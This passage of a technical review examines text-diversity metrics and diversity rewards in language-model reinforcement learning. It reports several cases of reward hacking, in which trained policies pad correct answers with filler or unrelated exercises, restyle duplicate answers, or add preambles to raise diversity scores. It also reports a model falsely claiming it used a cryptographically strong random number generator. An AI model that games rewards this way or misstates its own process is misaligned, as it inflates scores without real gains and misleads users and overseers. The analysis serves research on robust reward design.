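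It is debatable whether the high scores for nonsense are mistakes. In one example a frisbee throws a dog into the sky to catch the stars, and in another a dog throws a party for frisbees. The sentences differ in content but don't make sense. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity shouldn't be evaluated without considering quality.

To measure accuracy, they asked GPT-4o to rate the diversity of two sets from 1 to 5, repeated this five times and averaged the ratings. A metric was right about a pair of sets if it favoured the one with the higher average. Each pair was either two good sets or two bad ones, and pairs with nearly equal ratings did not count. The percentages of correct choices for GPT-4-turbo's sentences include:

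| Metric | Good sets | Bad sets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 73.5 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| Mean embedding distance | 72.3 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Vendi score of embeddings (a variant) | 80.2 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend content-based metrics, which use embeddings. The last column seems to support them, but most of the difference comes from the bad sets, where Self-BLEU was wrong almost three times out of four. On good sentences, it was about as accurate as the mean embedding distance. Self-BLEU probably did badly on the bad sets because it scores shuffled words above nonsense, while GPT-4o, whose instructions required common sense and a common theme, presumably chose the nonsense.

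The human check of GPT-4o's judgments didn't cover those sets. Five annotators with linguistic training compared 70 pairs of good sets and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. They agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So no person has confirmed the advantage of embeddings on the sets where it is largest. The advantage also disappeared on another task, explaining why an absurd statement is absurd, where Self-BLEU was right 77.3% of the time and the best embedding metric 77.4%.

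### Longer texts look less varied

Both studies compared sets of short texts of roughly similar length. Model outputs often differ considerably in length, which can affect a diversity score more than any difference in variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows this with the compression ratio, the size of a file divided by its size after compression with gzip. Gzip shortens text by replacing repeated strings, so a high ratio means a lot of repetition. News articles of about 450 words had a ratio of 2.62, and GPT-4's summaries of them, at about 55 words, had a ratio of 2.36, which made the summaries look more varied. The order reversed when every text was cut to the length of the shortest one for the same article, with ratios of 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4.

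The study has no human ratings of diversity. It relies on the expectation that journalists write more varied summaries than language models do, and checks which metrics show this difference. The average BERTScore between summaries did not show it, at 0.683 for the journalists and 0.684 for GPT-4. Flan-T5, an older model, scored 0.667, which would make it more diverse than either. After truncation, the six models scored between 0.670 and 0.674, and the journalists 0.674.

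This is weaker evidence against BERTScore than the lack of human ratings might suggest, because the score did show the expected difference elsewhere in the same paper. People wrote stories alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from a version of it trained to follow instructions. The stories averaged 370 to 375 words in all three groups. The average BERTScore was 0.604 for people writing alone, 0.613 with GPT-3 and 0.631 with the instruction-trained version, so the stories written with help were more alike. BERTScore may detect differences in variety in stories, where writers have enough freedom, but not in summaries, where the source article largely determines the content.

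For general use the paper recommends four scores, always together with the length of the texts:

- the compression ratio of the text
- the compression ratio of its part-of-speech tags, which shows repeated sentence patterns
- self-repetition, which measures how often runs of four words recur in other texts
- Self-BLEU

These four scores were selected because they overlap little with one another and mostly distinguish human from model text. But they all measure form, so a model that kept giving the same advice in different wording could do well on all four.

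Distinct-n has the best-known length bias: it falls as a text grows, because words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace this observation back to research on children's speech in the 1940s. They propose dividing the number of different words, $N$, by the number one would expect in a random text of the same length:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

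Here $C$ is the total number of words and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. If all words are equally likely, the chance that a particular word never occurs in $C$ draws is $((V-1)/V)^C$, and the denominator sums each word's chance of occurring at least once.

Liu and colleagues tested the adjustment on ten methods for training chatbots, whose answers crowdworkers had scored for diversity. The rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one set of conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. These gains are quite uncertain because there were only ten methods to rank. The adjustment separated two methods that had the same distinct score of 2.35. The one that gave longer answers had the higher adjusted score, 5.23 against 4.80, and the higher human score, 5.35 against 5.08.

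The correction makes much difference only for large collections of text. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of different words in a text of 1,000 words is about 984, so the adjusted score is almost the same as the original. For 100,000 words, the expected number is about 29,400. A typical group in reinforcement learning is ten answers of a hundred words each, so the adjustment leaves the length bias almost unchanged.

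### Counting different answers

Another way to measure variety is to judge whether each pair of texts gives essentially the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that takes this approach, using 1,100 prompts that allow many good responses. The researchers wrote 100 prompts asking for random choices, loosely specified facts, creative writing or opinions, and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

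Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent, and so are answers that differ only in tone or length.

People can't check every pair, so the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand. They used 1,000 of these to train an equivalence classifier based on DeBERTa. According to the paper's list of contributions, one person, Susan Holm, was responsible for the labelling, so the labels may reflect her view of what a user would find useful. The classifier outperformed BLEU, ROUGE (another measure of word overlap) and BERTScore, whose predictions diverged from the human labels.

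The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix, both with an $F_1$ of 0.811. $F_1$ equals $2t/(2t + e)$, where $t$ is the number of equivalent pairs the classifier recognizes and $e$ is the number of errors. At 79% accuracy, $e = 21$, and $t = 45$ gives 90/111, or 0.811. At 71%, $e = 29$, and no whole number $t$ gives 0.811, so 71% is probably a slip. With only 100 pairs, even the 79% has a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

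A program computes the distinct count by going through the ten answers in order. It compares each answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none matches.

One of the prompts asks for the best car to buy in 2023. All five of GPT-4o's printed answers recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, each introducing it differently, while eight people named eight different cars. Across all the prompts, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest of the 20 models, had the highest average, at 6.74. All 20 models have since been superseded.

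A model can give many different answers that are poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a utility score, which gives no credit for repeated answers, weights new ones by quality, and counts later answers less because a user may have stopped reading. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81 out of 10 for utility, while Gemma-2-2b scored 4.63 despite giving fewer different answers (5.66).

The distinct count can change a great deal while an n-gram metric stays almost still. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports both on the NoveltyBench prompts, before and after ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for quality alone:

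| Model | Distinct count | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| The same after training for quality | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| The same after training for quality | 2.31 | 94.6% |

The smaller model lost about 60% of its different answers and only 1.1 points of Distinct-4. In the larger model the two measures moved in opposite directions. (The count of 2.28 given earlier for training on quality alone belongs to a variant that scales the rewards differently.)

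Long texts seldom repeat a run of four words, even when they make the same recommendation, so Distinct-4 starts near its maximum and can rise very little. The paper describes it as the average number of distinct 4-grams divided by length. If this means an average over single answers, the score doesn't measure repetition between answers.

The distinct counts also come from a classifier, a version retrained to read longer texts, not from people. Its errors alone could explain the fall from 5.28 to 2.08 only if they were much more frequent on one model's answers than on the other's. That is possible if training changed the length or style of the answers, but a real loss of variety is the simpler explanation.

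### When a model is trained on the score

A metric may agree with human judges on ordinary text and still be a poor reward. Suppose that people have ranked 1,000 sets of answers by variety, and a metric puts 990 of them in the right order. The other ten are the least varied, but the metric ranks them highest because they contain near-copies with different filler. The rank correlation over all 1,000 sets is still 0.94, higher than that of any metric in the tests above. But maximising the score would select one of the ten worst sets.

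Ordinary text contains few such sets because form and content tend to vary together. Tevet and Berant observe that it is almost impossible to say different things without using different words, which is why even distinct-n correlated at 0.57 with the content of story endings. But a writer, or a policy in training, can easily rephrase a single idea again and again.

The selected half of McDiv gives some impression of what happens when wording no longer indicates content. Distinct-n's correlation dropped to zero and BERTScore's fell by around 40%. But people wrote those texts without knowing about the metrics, and Tevet and Berant only chose among them. A policy can produce texts that no crowdworker would write, such as a correct solution followed by an unrelated problem. None of the studies that compared metrics with people or with GPT-4o included outputs from a model trained to raise those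 metrics.

A metric with a weak correlation can still be useful as a reward. The 4-gram reward described earlier increased the distinct count on open-ended requests, even though Distinct-4 is a poor guide to that count. Conversely, the embeddings that came closest to human judgement in Tevet and Berant's content test belong to the same family as those in the reward that Chen and colleagues' policy exploited.

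## Do quality conditions and penalties stop the exploit?

A designer can keep the similarity-based score but limit how it contributes to the reward. The usual methods are to count it only for texts that pass a quality test, to cap it, or to subtract penalties for length and other side effects. The score still rises with any kind of dissimilarity, so the value of each method depends on which edits it stops from raising the reward. Three kinds of edit are useful test cases. Random text is a string of unrelated words. Fluent filler reads well but contributes nothing, like a polite preamble or a second exercise after the answer. A restyled duplicate gives an old answer in a new tone or format.

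### Adding or multiplying

Suppose that a response has a quality $q$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a diversity score $d$ between 0 and 1. The reward could be the sum $q + wd$, where $w$ is the weight of diversity, or the product $qd$. In this invented example, padding raises $d$ from 0.2 to 0.7:

| Response | $q$ | $d$ | Sum, $w = 1$ | Sum, $w = 3$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
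| Plain correct answer | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Padded wrong answer | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Padded correct answer | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

At a weight of 3, the sum is higher for the padded wrong answer than for the plain correct one. The two score equally at a weight of 2, but a designer can't know this threshold in advance because it depends on how much padding adds to $d$. The product is zero for any wrong answer, however unusual.

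But the padded correct answer earns the most under every rule. Padding raises the reward especially sharply under the product, by a factor of 3.5, compared with about 1.4 under the sum with a weight of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* used a product for its 4-gram reward, and the policy trained on it padded its correct answers.

If quality is scored on a scale, multiplying it by diversity also lets high diversity make up for poor quality. A padded response with a quality of 0.5 would receive 0.35, more than a flawless plain one. A quality gate set at 0.8 would give the padded response no diversity reward. Multiplying also gives a correct answer identical to all the others no more reward than a wrong one, because its $d$ is 0. A sum with a gate would still give that answer 1 for correctness.

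*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, multiplies at a later stage. It takes a sample's advantage, which measures how far the sample's reward is above or below the usual level, and multiplies it by a score for how isolated the image is from others. According to the paper, this avoids the delicate tuning that a sum needs to keep one term from dominating the other. *GARDO* multiplies only positive advantages, so only images that are both good and novel get a boost. Otherwise, a novel image of below-average quality would receive a larger penalty than a common image of the same quality.

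### When diversity outweighs quality

Diversity Quality Optimization, Chen and colleagues' method, adds its quality and diversity terms together. Using only a tenth of the identity matrix lowered its quality score on Dolly from 6.56 to 3.44, while its Self-BLEU diversity score rose from 0.46 to 0.79.

The size of the rewards helps explain this. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the identity matrix. In a group of four, each response earns a diversity reward of $\log\frac{\gamma(4+\gamma)}{3+\gamma}$ if all four are copies and $\log(1+\gamma)$ if all four embeddings are at right angles:

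| $\gamma$ | Four copies | Four at right angles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | −2.02 | 0.10 | 2.12 |

Chen and colleagues divide the quality reward by its highest observed value, so it reaches about 1 at most. With the full identity matrix, moving from identical outputs to outputs whose embeddings are at right angles adds less than half that maximum to the reward. The same change adds more than twice the maximum when only a tenth of the identity matrix is used, so a policy can give up all of its quality reward and still increase its total reward.

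Raising the weight of diversity directly had a milder effect. When Chen and colleagues doubled it and kept the full identity matrix, which raises the difference from 0.47 to 0.94, the share of distinct 4-grams rose from 0.69 to 0.82 and quality fell only from 5.92 to 5.42. (The 5.92 comes from a different table in the paper, and the gap between it and 6.56 gives some idea of how much these scores vary for what appears to be the same setting.)

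### Paying only for correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* combines a gate with a cap. Its method, DIVER, samples eight responses to each mathematics problem. In one version, the diversity $d$ of a response is its average value of 1 − BLEU against the other seven. The reward is

$$r' = r + \lambda \cdot \min(d, \sigma) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last factor is the gate. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 and falls during training, so that the policy explores early and concentrates on accuracy later. The limit $\sigma$, which is 0.65, "clips" the diversity reward. A response with a $d$ of 0.9 earns no more than one with 0.65, so filler beyond that point earns nothing, and the bonus can never exceed 0.065.

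The researchers compared four versions of the reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the paper describes the results in words and curves:

| Responses that earn the diversity reward | Response length | Test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | No explosion reported | Best of the four |
| Wrong ones only | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All, with a length penalty | Explosion reduced | Still poor |

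The bonus is at most 0.065, while a correct answer is worth 1. It likely did so much damage because the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), standardizes the rewards within each group, subtracting the group's mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and that a long one has a $d$ of 0.65 while the others have 0.45. The bonuses are 0.065 and 0.045. After standardization, the long response has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Without a diversity reward, one correct response and seven wrong ones would produce the same advantages.

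The diversity bonus is therefore the only signal on problems the policy can't yet solve, and it acts at full strength. Reducing $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because it cancels in the division. A length penalty discourages one way to be different, but the bonus still rewards the policy for being wrong in other new ways. With the gate, all eight wrong answers earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. In a mixed group, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. This would also explain why accuracy changed little when the researchers tried other values of $\lambda$ with the gate in place.

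Standardization also encourages padding when all eight answers are correct, because the most dissimilar answer can again receive an advantage of 2.65 for a tiny difference in wording. Here the cap is more useful than a small $\lambda$, because all responses that reach it earn the same bonus. In the paper's tests, the trained model had an average $d$ of 0.70, so many of its responses were probably above the cap, although its reward also included a second diversity score.

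The paper also offers a theoretical safeguard, a theorem that the diversity bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The bonus uses potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in some quantity at each step, here the diversity of the text so far. These rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value, so they can't affect the choice of policy if every finished response has a final value of 0. But in DIVER, the final value is the diversity score of the finished response. The more diverse of two correct answers therefore gets a higher reward, even though the original reward treats them as equally good. Without a gate, a large enough $\lambda$ would also make a diverse wrong answer score higher than a plain correct one. Since the theorem doesn't protect this reward, the protection has to come from the gate.

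DIVER with the BLEU-based reward averaged 42.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for the same algorithm without a diversity reward. On three benchmarks from other fields, it averaged 58.4%, compared with 55.2% without the reward. Some evidence suggests that the policy did not pad its responses heavily. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked DIVER's responses best in 76.4% of comparisons with the original model and three other training methods. Its criteria included relevance and efficiency, and irrelevant additions should have made a response worse on both.

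It isn't clear why DIVER avoided the padding that appeared with the 4-gram reward, which was also given only for correct answers. The cap is one possible reason, but the paper doesn't test the method without it.

### Scoring the whole response

The GSM8K exploit worked because the outcome reward ignored any text after a correct answer. A reward model that scores the entire response penalizes such padding. In the earlier calculation, adding different filler to each of four identical solutions raised the diversity reward from 0.22 to 0.56. If the quality score can reach about 1, this padding raises the total reward only when it lowers the quality score by less than 0.34. An unfinished exercise about powers of 5 after a question about coins may well lower it by more than that. A friendly closing remark would probably lower it much less, but would also add less to the diversity reward.

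When a reward model replaced the outcome reward, the exploit disappeared and diversity on GSM8K still rose, with the share of distinct 4-grams increasing from 0.32 to 0.42. Single-attempt performance was about the same as with training on quality alone (76.3 compared with 76.8), but the best result over ten attempts improved from 87.9 to 91.2, which suggests that some of the new variety was useful. Chen and colleagues list the need for a suitable reward model as a limitation, since much work on reasoning relies on outcome rewards.

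### A threshold for each prompt

The most elaborate combination of repairs is in *Forty Shades of Blue*. The paper's method, MoDA, samples six responses to each prompt, each under a different instruction of the form "You are role 3". The numbers have no set meaning, and the policy learns by itself what to do with them. The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}} + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{lang}} + r_{\text{fmt}}$$

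Here $r_{\text{qual}}$ is the quality reward, $g_i$ is the gate (1 or 0), and $d_i$ is half the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five responses. The last three terms penalize excessive length, the wrong language, and faulty formatting or mention of the role number.

The gate adapts to the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the original model. With $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ for their lowest, mean and highest scores, the threshold is

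$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

If the five scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the threshold would be 3.5. Four of the original five responses would pass, so the gate only excludes responses that are much worse than usual. The quality reward rises with the score but levels off well above the threshold. Diversity has a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so once a response passes the gate, the policy can gain far more reward by making it different than by making it better.

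The researchers also trained versions without the gate. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with and without the role instruction, and the mean embedding distance between responses to open-ended prompts:

| Reward in training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, roles in the prompt | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
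| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Mean distances close to 1 are suspiciously high for responses to the same prompt. With the higher weights, the sum produced almost the same result as no quality reward. One of the seven benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, and guessing on that one alone would give an average of about 7% across all seven. Policies that average below 6% have evidently stopped answering most of the questions. The gate prevented this collapse even though MoDA's usual diversity weight is 100.

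The gain over the sum with a weight of 1 is much smaller, at 3.6 points of accuracy with roles and 0.053 in distance. Elsewhere the paper reports a distance of 0.482 for MoDA on the same kind of prompt. The models in the table trained for two epochs instead of four, which might explain the difference, but the accuracy without roles is 73.2% in both places.

Accuracy measured without the role instruction is a poor warning sign of collapse. It was still above 60% in the versions that collapsed, because the damage appeared only when the role instruction was present. The paper still uses this accuracy to measure quality for the open-ended prompts in its main results.

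The paper doesn't report separate results for the penalties. It only mentions that without the language penalty, quality sometimes drops because the policy starts to mix languages. The length penalty applies only above 512 tokens, so a response to "Name a shade of blue" could contain hundreds of tokens of filler without being penalized for length. OpenAI's length penalty was also limited, since it could cut the reward by at most half.

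Fluent filler did pass the quality test. After training with MoDA, another model, GLM-4-9B, began its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...". On NoveltyBench, removing them raised the quality score from 2.739 to 3.302, but GLM-4-9B had scored 4.14 before training, so the preambles account for only about 40% of the loss. The researchers attribute the preambles to the reward model used as the quality test, which tends to favour long responses. This is plausible, since a preamble shared by many responses would lower their diversity score.

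A similar concern applies to a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning before answering. MoDA raised its mean embedding distance on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, even though that score gives credit for several different good answers. NoveltyBench uses a different reward model from the one in MoDA's gate, so responses that pass the gate may still get low scores from another reward model.

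### Old answers in a new style

A quality test compares a response with a standard, not with the other responses. A restyled duplicate is usually as good as the original, so it passes any gate that the original passes. The repairs therefore differ in what they do about each edit:

| Repair | Random text | Fluent filler | Restyled duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the diversity reward | Limits the gain | Limits the gain | Limits the gain |
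| Length penalty | Discourages long additions | Discourages long additions | No effect at equal length |
| Final-answer gate | Blocks it in place of an answer, but not after one | No effect after a correct answer | No effect |
| Reward-model gate on the whole response | Blocks most of it | Blocks some, may encourage some | No effect |
| Language penalty | Blocks text in the wrong language | No effect in the right language | Blocks translations only |

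No study has tested all the repairs against the same three edits, so these entries are inferred from how the rewards work. The printed outputs do include examples of restyling. DIVER illustrates its "diverse yet coherent reasoning paths" with two solutions to a problem about sequences of real numbers. Both reduce the problem to sequences of 1 and −1 with an even number of −1s, and both count $2^{k-1}$ of them. They differ mainly in how they justify the count.

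DIVER's alternative diversity score is the share of a response's formulas that appear in none of the other responses. It is meant to capture the reasoning rather than the wording. But the program extracts formulas as strings, and the paper describes no step that puts them in a standard form. If there is no such step, writing $1 + x$ instead of $x + 1$ would count as a new formula.

MoDA's outputs contain real variety as well as restyling. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original model. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six, and the trained model named six different books.

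The results were more mixed when the prompt asked for a rum cocktail. The original model alternated between the piña colada and the margarita, which is normally made with tequila. MoDA's six roles gave six names, but four of the recipes combine dark rum, lime juice and a sweetener, and three of those also contain pineapple juice. The introductions vary more than the drinks. One role reminisces about dancing with rum in the moonlight, and another sets the scene in a fictional world's library before giving the recipe. In the mathematics studies the filler came after the answer, but these openings suggest that a policy can also learn to put it first. Such openings may be part of the appeal in creative writing, but someone who wanted six different drinks would get fewer than the names suggest.

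Some designers add a check on what makes two responses different. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains a model on industrial optimisation problems and has it declare which solution strategy it is using. Correct responses earn a larger bonus if their strategy is rare in the group. The model could exploit this by changing only the label, so a program first uses simple rules to check that the declared strategy matches the content of the response. This blocks duplicates that differ only in their label, but it relies on strategies that a program can recognise, which are easier to specify for an optimisation problem than for a story or a piece of advice.

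## Does judging sameness of meaning work better than measuring distance?

A distance-based reward increases slightly with almost any difference between two texts. The alternative is to make a yes/no judgment about whether the texts give essentially the same answer, and reward them only if they don't. A friendlier sign-off then earns no extra reward unless it changes the judgment. NoveltyBench's equivalence classifier makes this kind of judgment, and DARLING, the main method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses such a classifier to compute a reward.

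### From verdicts to a reward

For each prompt, the policy writes $n$ responses, and the diversity of a response $y_i$ is the share of the others that differ from it:

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the classifier judges two responses different and 0 if it judges them equivalent. The paper's example has four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", while the other two resemble neither these nor each other. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3, and each of the remaining jokes scores 3/3. (The printed definition of $d$ is the wrong way round, with 1 for equivalent pairs. The bug jokes would then score 1/3 and the others 0, so the policy would earn more by repeating itself.)

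DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward. If all four jokes had a quality of 0.9, the bug jokes would earn 0.6 and the others 0.9.

Among $n$ sampled responses, one in a group of $m$ equivalent responses scores $(n-m)/(n-1)$. DARLING samples eight responses per prompt, so a response scores 0 if all the others repeat it, 0.57 if three others do and 0.86 if only one does. Any two different answers count as 1 apart, so an outlier scores no higher than any other answer that appears only once. A set with a duplicate can therefore never outscore a set without one, whereas it can under mean embedding distance.

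DARLING's classifier for general prompts was trained on NoveltyBench's hand-labelled pairs. The researchers trained a new one because NoveltyBench's classifier reads at most 512 tokens, while a response in DARLING's training can have 1,024. The new classifier reads up to 8,192 tokens and is about as accurate on the 100 held-out pairs (78%, compared with 79% for NoveltyBench's).

For mathematics, the researchers collected solutions from eight language models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label pairs of them as same or different. A classifier trained on these labels reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples, but this measures agreement with Llama, not with people. The labelling instructions are also generous, since they count two solutions with the same general approach as different if they diverge in crucial steps.

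### The classifier against the 4-gram reward

Training for quality alone cut the 8B Llama model's distinct count from 5.28 to 2.08, whereas DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.49, and raised the 70B model's count from 2.95 to 4.26. Quality also improved. GPT-4o compared the responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and with a correction for length, the 70B model won 80.4% of the comparisons after DARLING and 73.3% after training for quality alone.

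DARLING also changes the training algorithm, however. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The researchers trained the 8B model with and without the division, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Reward | Distinct count, with division | Distinct count, without | Win rate, with division | Win rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7% | 52.6% |
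| Quality × 4-gram score | 2.79 | 3.59 | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| Quality × classifier score | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6% | 55.2% |

More than half of the gain in win rate, from 48.7% to 55.2%, comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation, not from diversity. The classifier produces more distinct answers than the 4-gram reward in both settings, by 1.90 without the division and 0.56 with it. The paper's explanation is that quality scores are noisy and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise.

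Multiplying quality by diversity seems to matter less than the classifier. When the researchers put the two on the same scale and added them instead, the distinct count was 5.23 and the win rate was 53.2%.

Like many of the evaluations described earlier, the distinct counts are not fully independent of the reward. NoveltyBench's counting classifier and DARLING's reward classifier were trained on the same labelled pairs. If both make the same mistakes, a policy that learns to exploit one will also score well on the other.

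The mathematics results don't have this problem, because they depend only on the model's final answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%, averaged over four sets of competition problems, and single-attempt accuracy from 23.4% to 26.9%. The 4-gram reward, which led to padding, changed each figure by only about one point. With the 14B model, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.9 points in the paper's full results, although its text gives the gain as 1.9.

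Most of the sets are small, but the rate over 128 attempts rose on every set with both models. This is the best evidence that a classifier can reward useful variety. It doesn't show that the policy learned more ways to solve each problem, since a model can also succeed more often by making different mistakes on different attempts.

### Recommending the same store twice

In one of the printed examples, a user asks where to shop online for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without the thought process. Before training, the 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it recommends Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons.

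It is more sensible to count the two Bellroy answers as one, because this user asked only for a store and explicitly didn't want the reasoning. The paper describes them as meaningfully distinct because their rationales differ. The first praises the slim designs and card slots, the second mentions the range of styles, the photos and the price, and both mention the warranty. Someone comparing brands might learn something from the second answer. Even with the two counted as one, the model went from one store to three, which is a real gain.

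The reasons can affect the reward. The two Bellroy answers each score 2/3 if the classifier treats them as equivalent, but 1 if their different reasons lead it to call them different. The potential gain is larger when the policy repeats itself more. Suppose all eight responses name the same store and so earn nothing. If one adds enough detail for the classifier to call it different from the rest, its diversity score rises to 1, while the others get 1/7. In the toy model of embeddings, filler of equal weight in one response would put it only 0.29 from the plain copies. A yes/no verdict therefore gives no reward for edits too small to change it, but the full reward for any edit that does.

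The classifier is 78% accurate, so it will sometimes label repeated answers as different by chance. Each such error rewards whatever details the response happened to contain, which means a policy can find an exploitable pattern even without partial reward for getting close to one.

Two other examples fit this concern. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original model always answered 53. The trained model answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of these four answers included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that is only writing text does not do. When asked for a random animal, the trained model answered with the quokka twice, once briefly and once with a list of facts about its habitat.

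The diversity reward may not have caused these additions. The paper doesn't report how the classifier judged the repeated answers, and it compares the outputs with those of the original model rather than those of a model trained for quality alone. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so the quality reward could also have caused the additions.

### What counts as the same answer?

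The wallet example is hard to settle because sameness depends on what the user wants. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types, each with its own standard for sameness. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time, while a request to name any Spanish-speaking country allows many answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem count as different if they use different strategies, and two stories count as different if they vary in creative elements such as plot or genre.

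To test this idea, Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Half of the people used their own judgement and half saw the standard for the type of prompt. The majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, so the standards are close to what people apply anyway. The automatic scores had the following correlations with the majority verdict of the people who used their own judgement:

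| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Language-model judges told the standard for each type (three models) | 0.90–0.94 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.63 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 |
| Compression | 0.28 |

The equivalence classifier matched human judgement less closely than embedding distance did, so a yes/no verdict isn't automatically better. On prompts with many correct answers, such as naming any Spanish-speaking country, the classifier's correlation with human judgement was only 0.13, though each prompt type had just 15 pairs. NoveltyBench's own comparison favoured the classifier, but it did not include embedding distance and used labels from the same source as the classifier's training data.

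The test was also somewhat easy for the language-model judges. Jain and colleagues gave them the correct type of each prompt, which a deployed system would have to infer. Commercial models classified prompts correctly about 85% of the time, and open-weight models about half the time. Two of the three methods for producing the pairs also prompted GPT-4o for exactly the kind of difference that the judges then looked for.

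Judging answers in pairs also doesn't always sort them into clear groups. For example, a classifier might reasonably match the travel tip "visit Lisbon and Porto" with both "visit Lisbon" and "visit Porto", but not match those two with each other. The number of groups then depends on the procedure. NoveltyBench compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group, so if the combined tip comes second, the last tip is equally likely to join the first group or start a second one. If the combined tip comes last, there are always two groups.

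DARLING's formula averages over pairs, so it doesn't need groups. It would give the two single-city tips 1/2 each and the combined tip 0. But the paper also describes the responses as divided into groups, and it doesn't say how to group them when verdicts conflict. If all responses linked by a chain of matches formed one group, all three tips would score 0.

### Language models as judges of variety

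A language model can judge variety without training on labelled pairs, and researchers increasingly use one in place of human raters. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the variety of responses from a model trained with their method, DQO, and a model trained for quality alone. To check its judgments, they asked people to compare the two models' responses to 18 prompts and score from 0 to 1 how strongly they considered DQO's more diverse. They report that GPT-4o-mini's scores correlate highly with the human scores.

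The printed scores don't support this. Their Pearson correlation is 0.41, and with so few prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.74. Without the one prompt where both scores were lowest, the correlation drops to 0.25. The judge and the people did favour DQO on the same 16 prompts, but this is a weak test because people never favoured the other model, so a judge that always chose DQO would have agreed with them at least as often.

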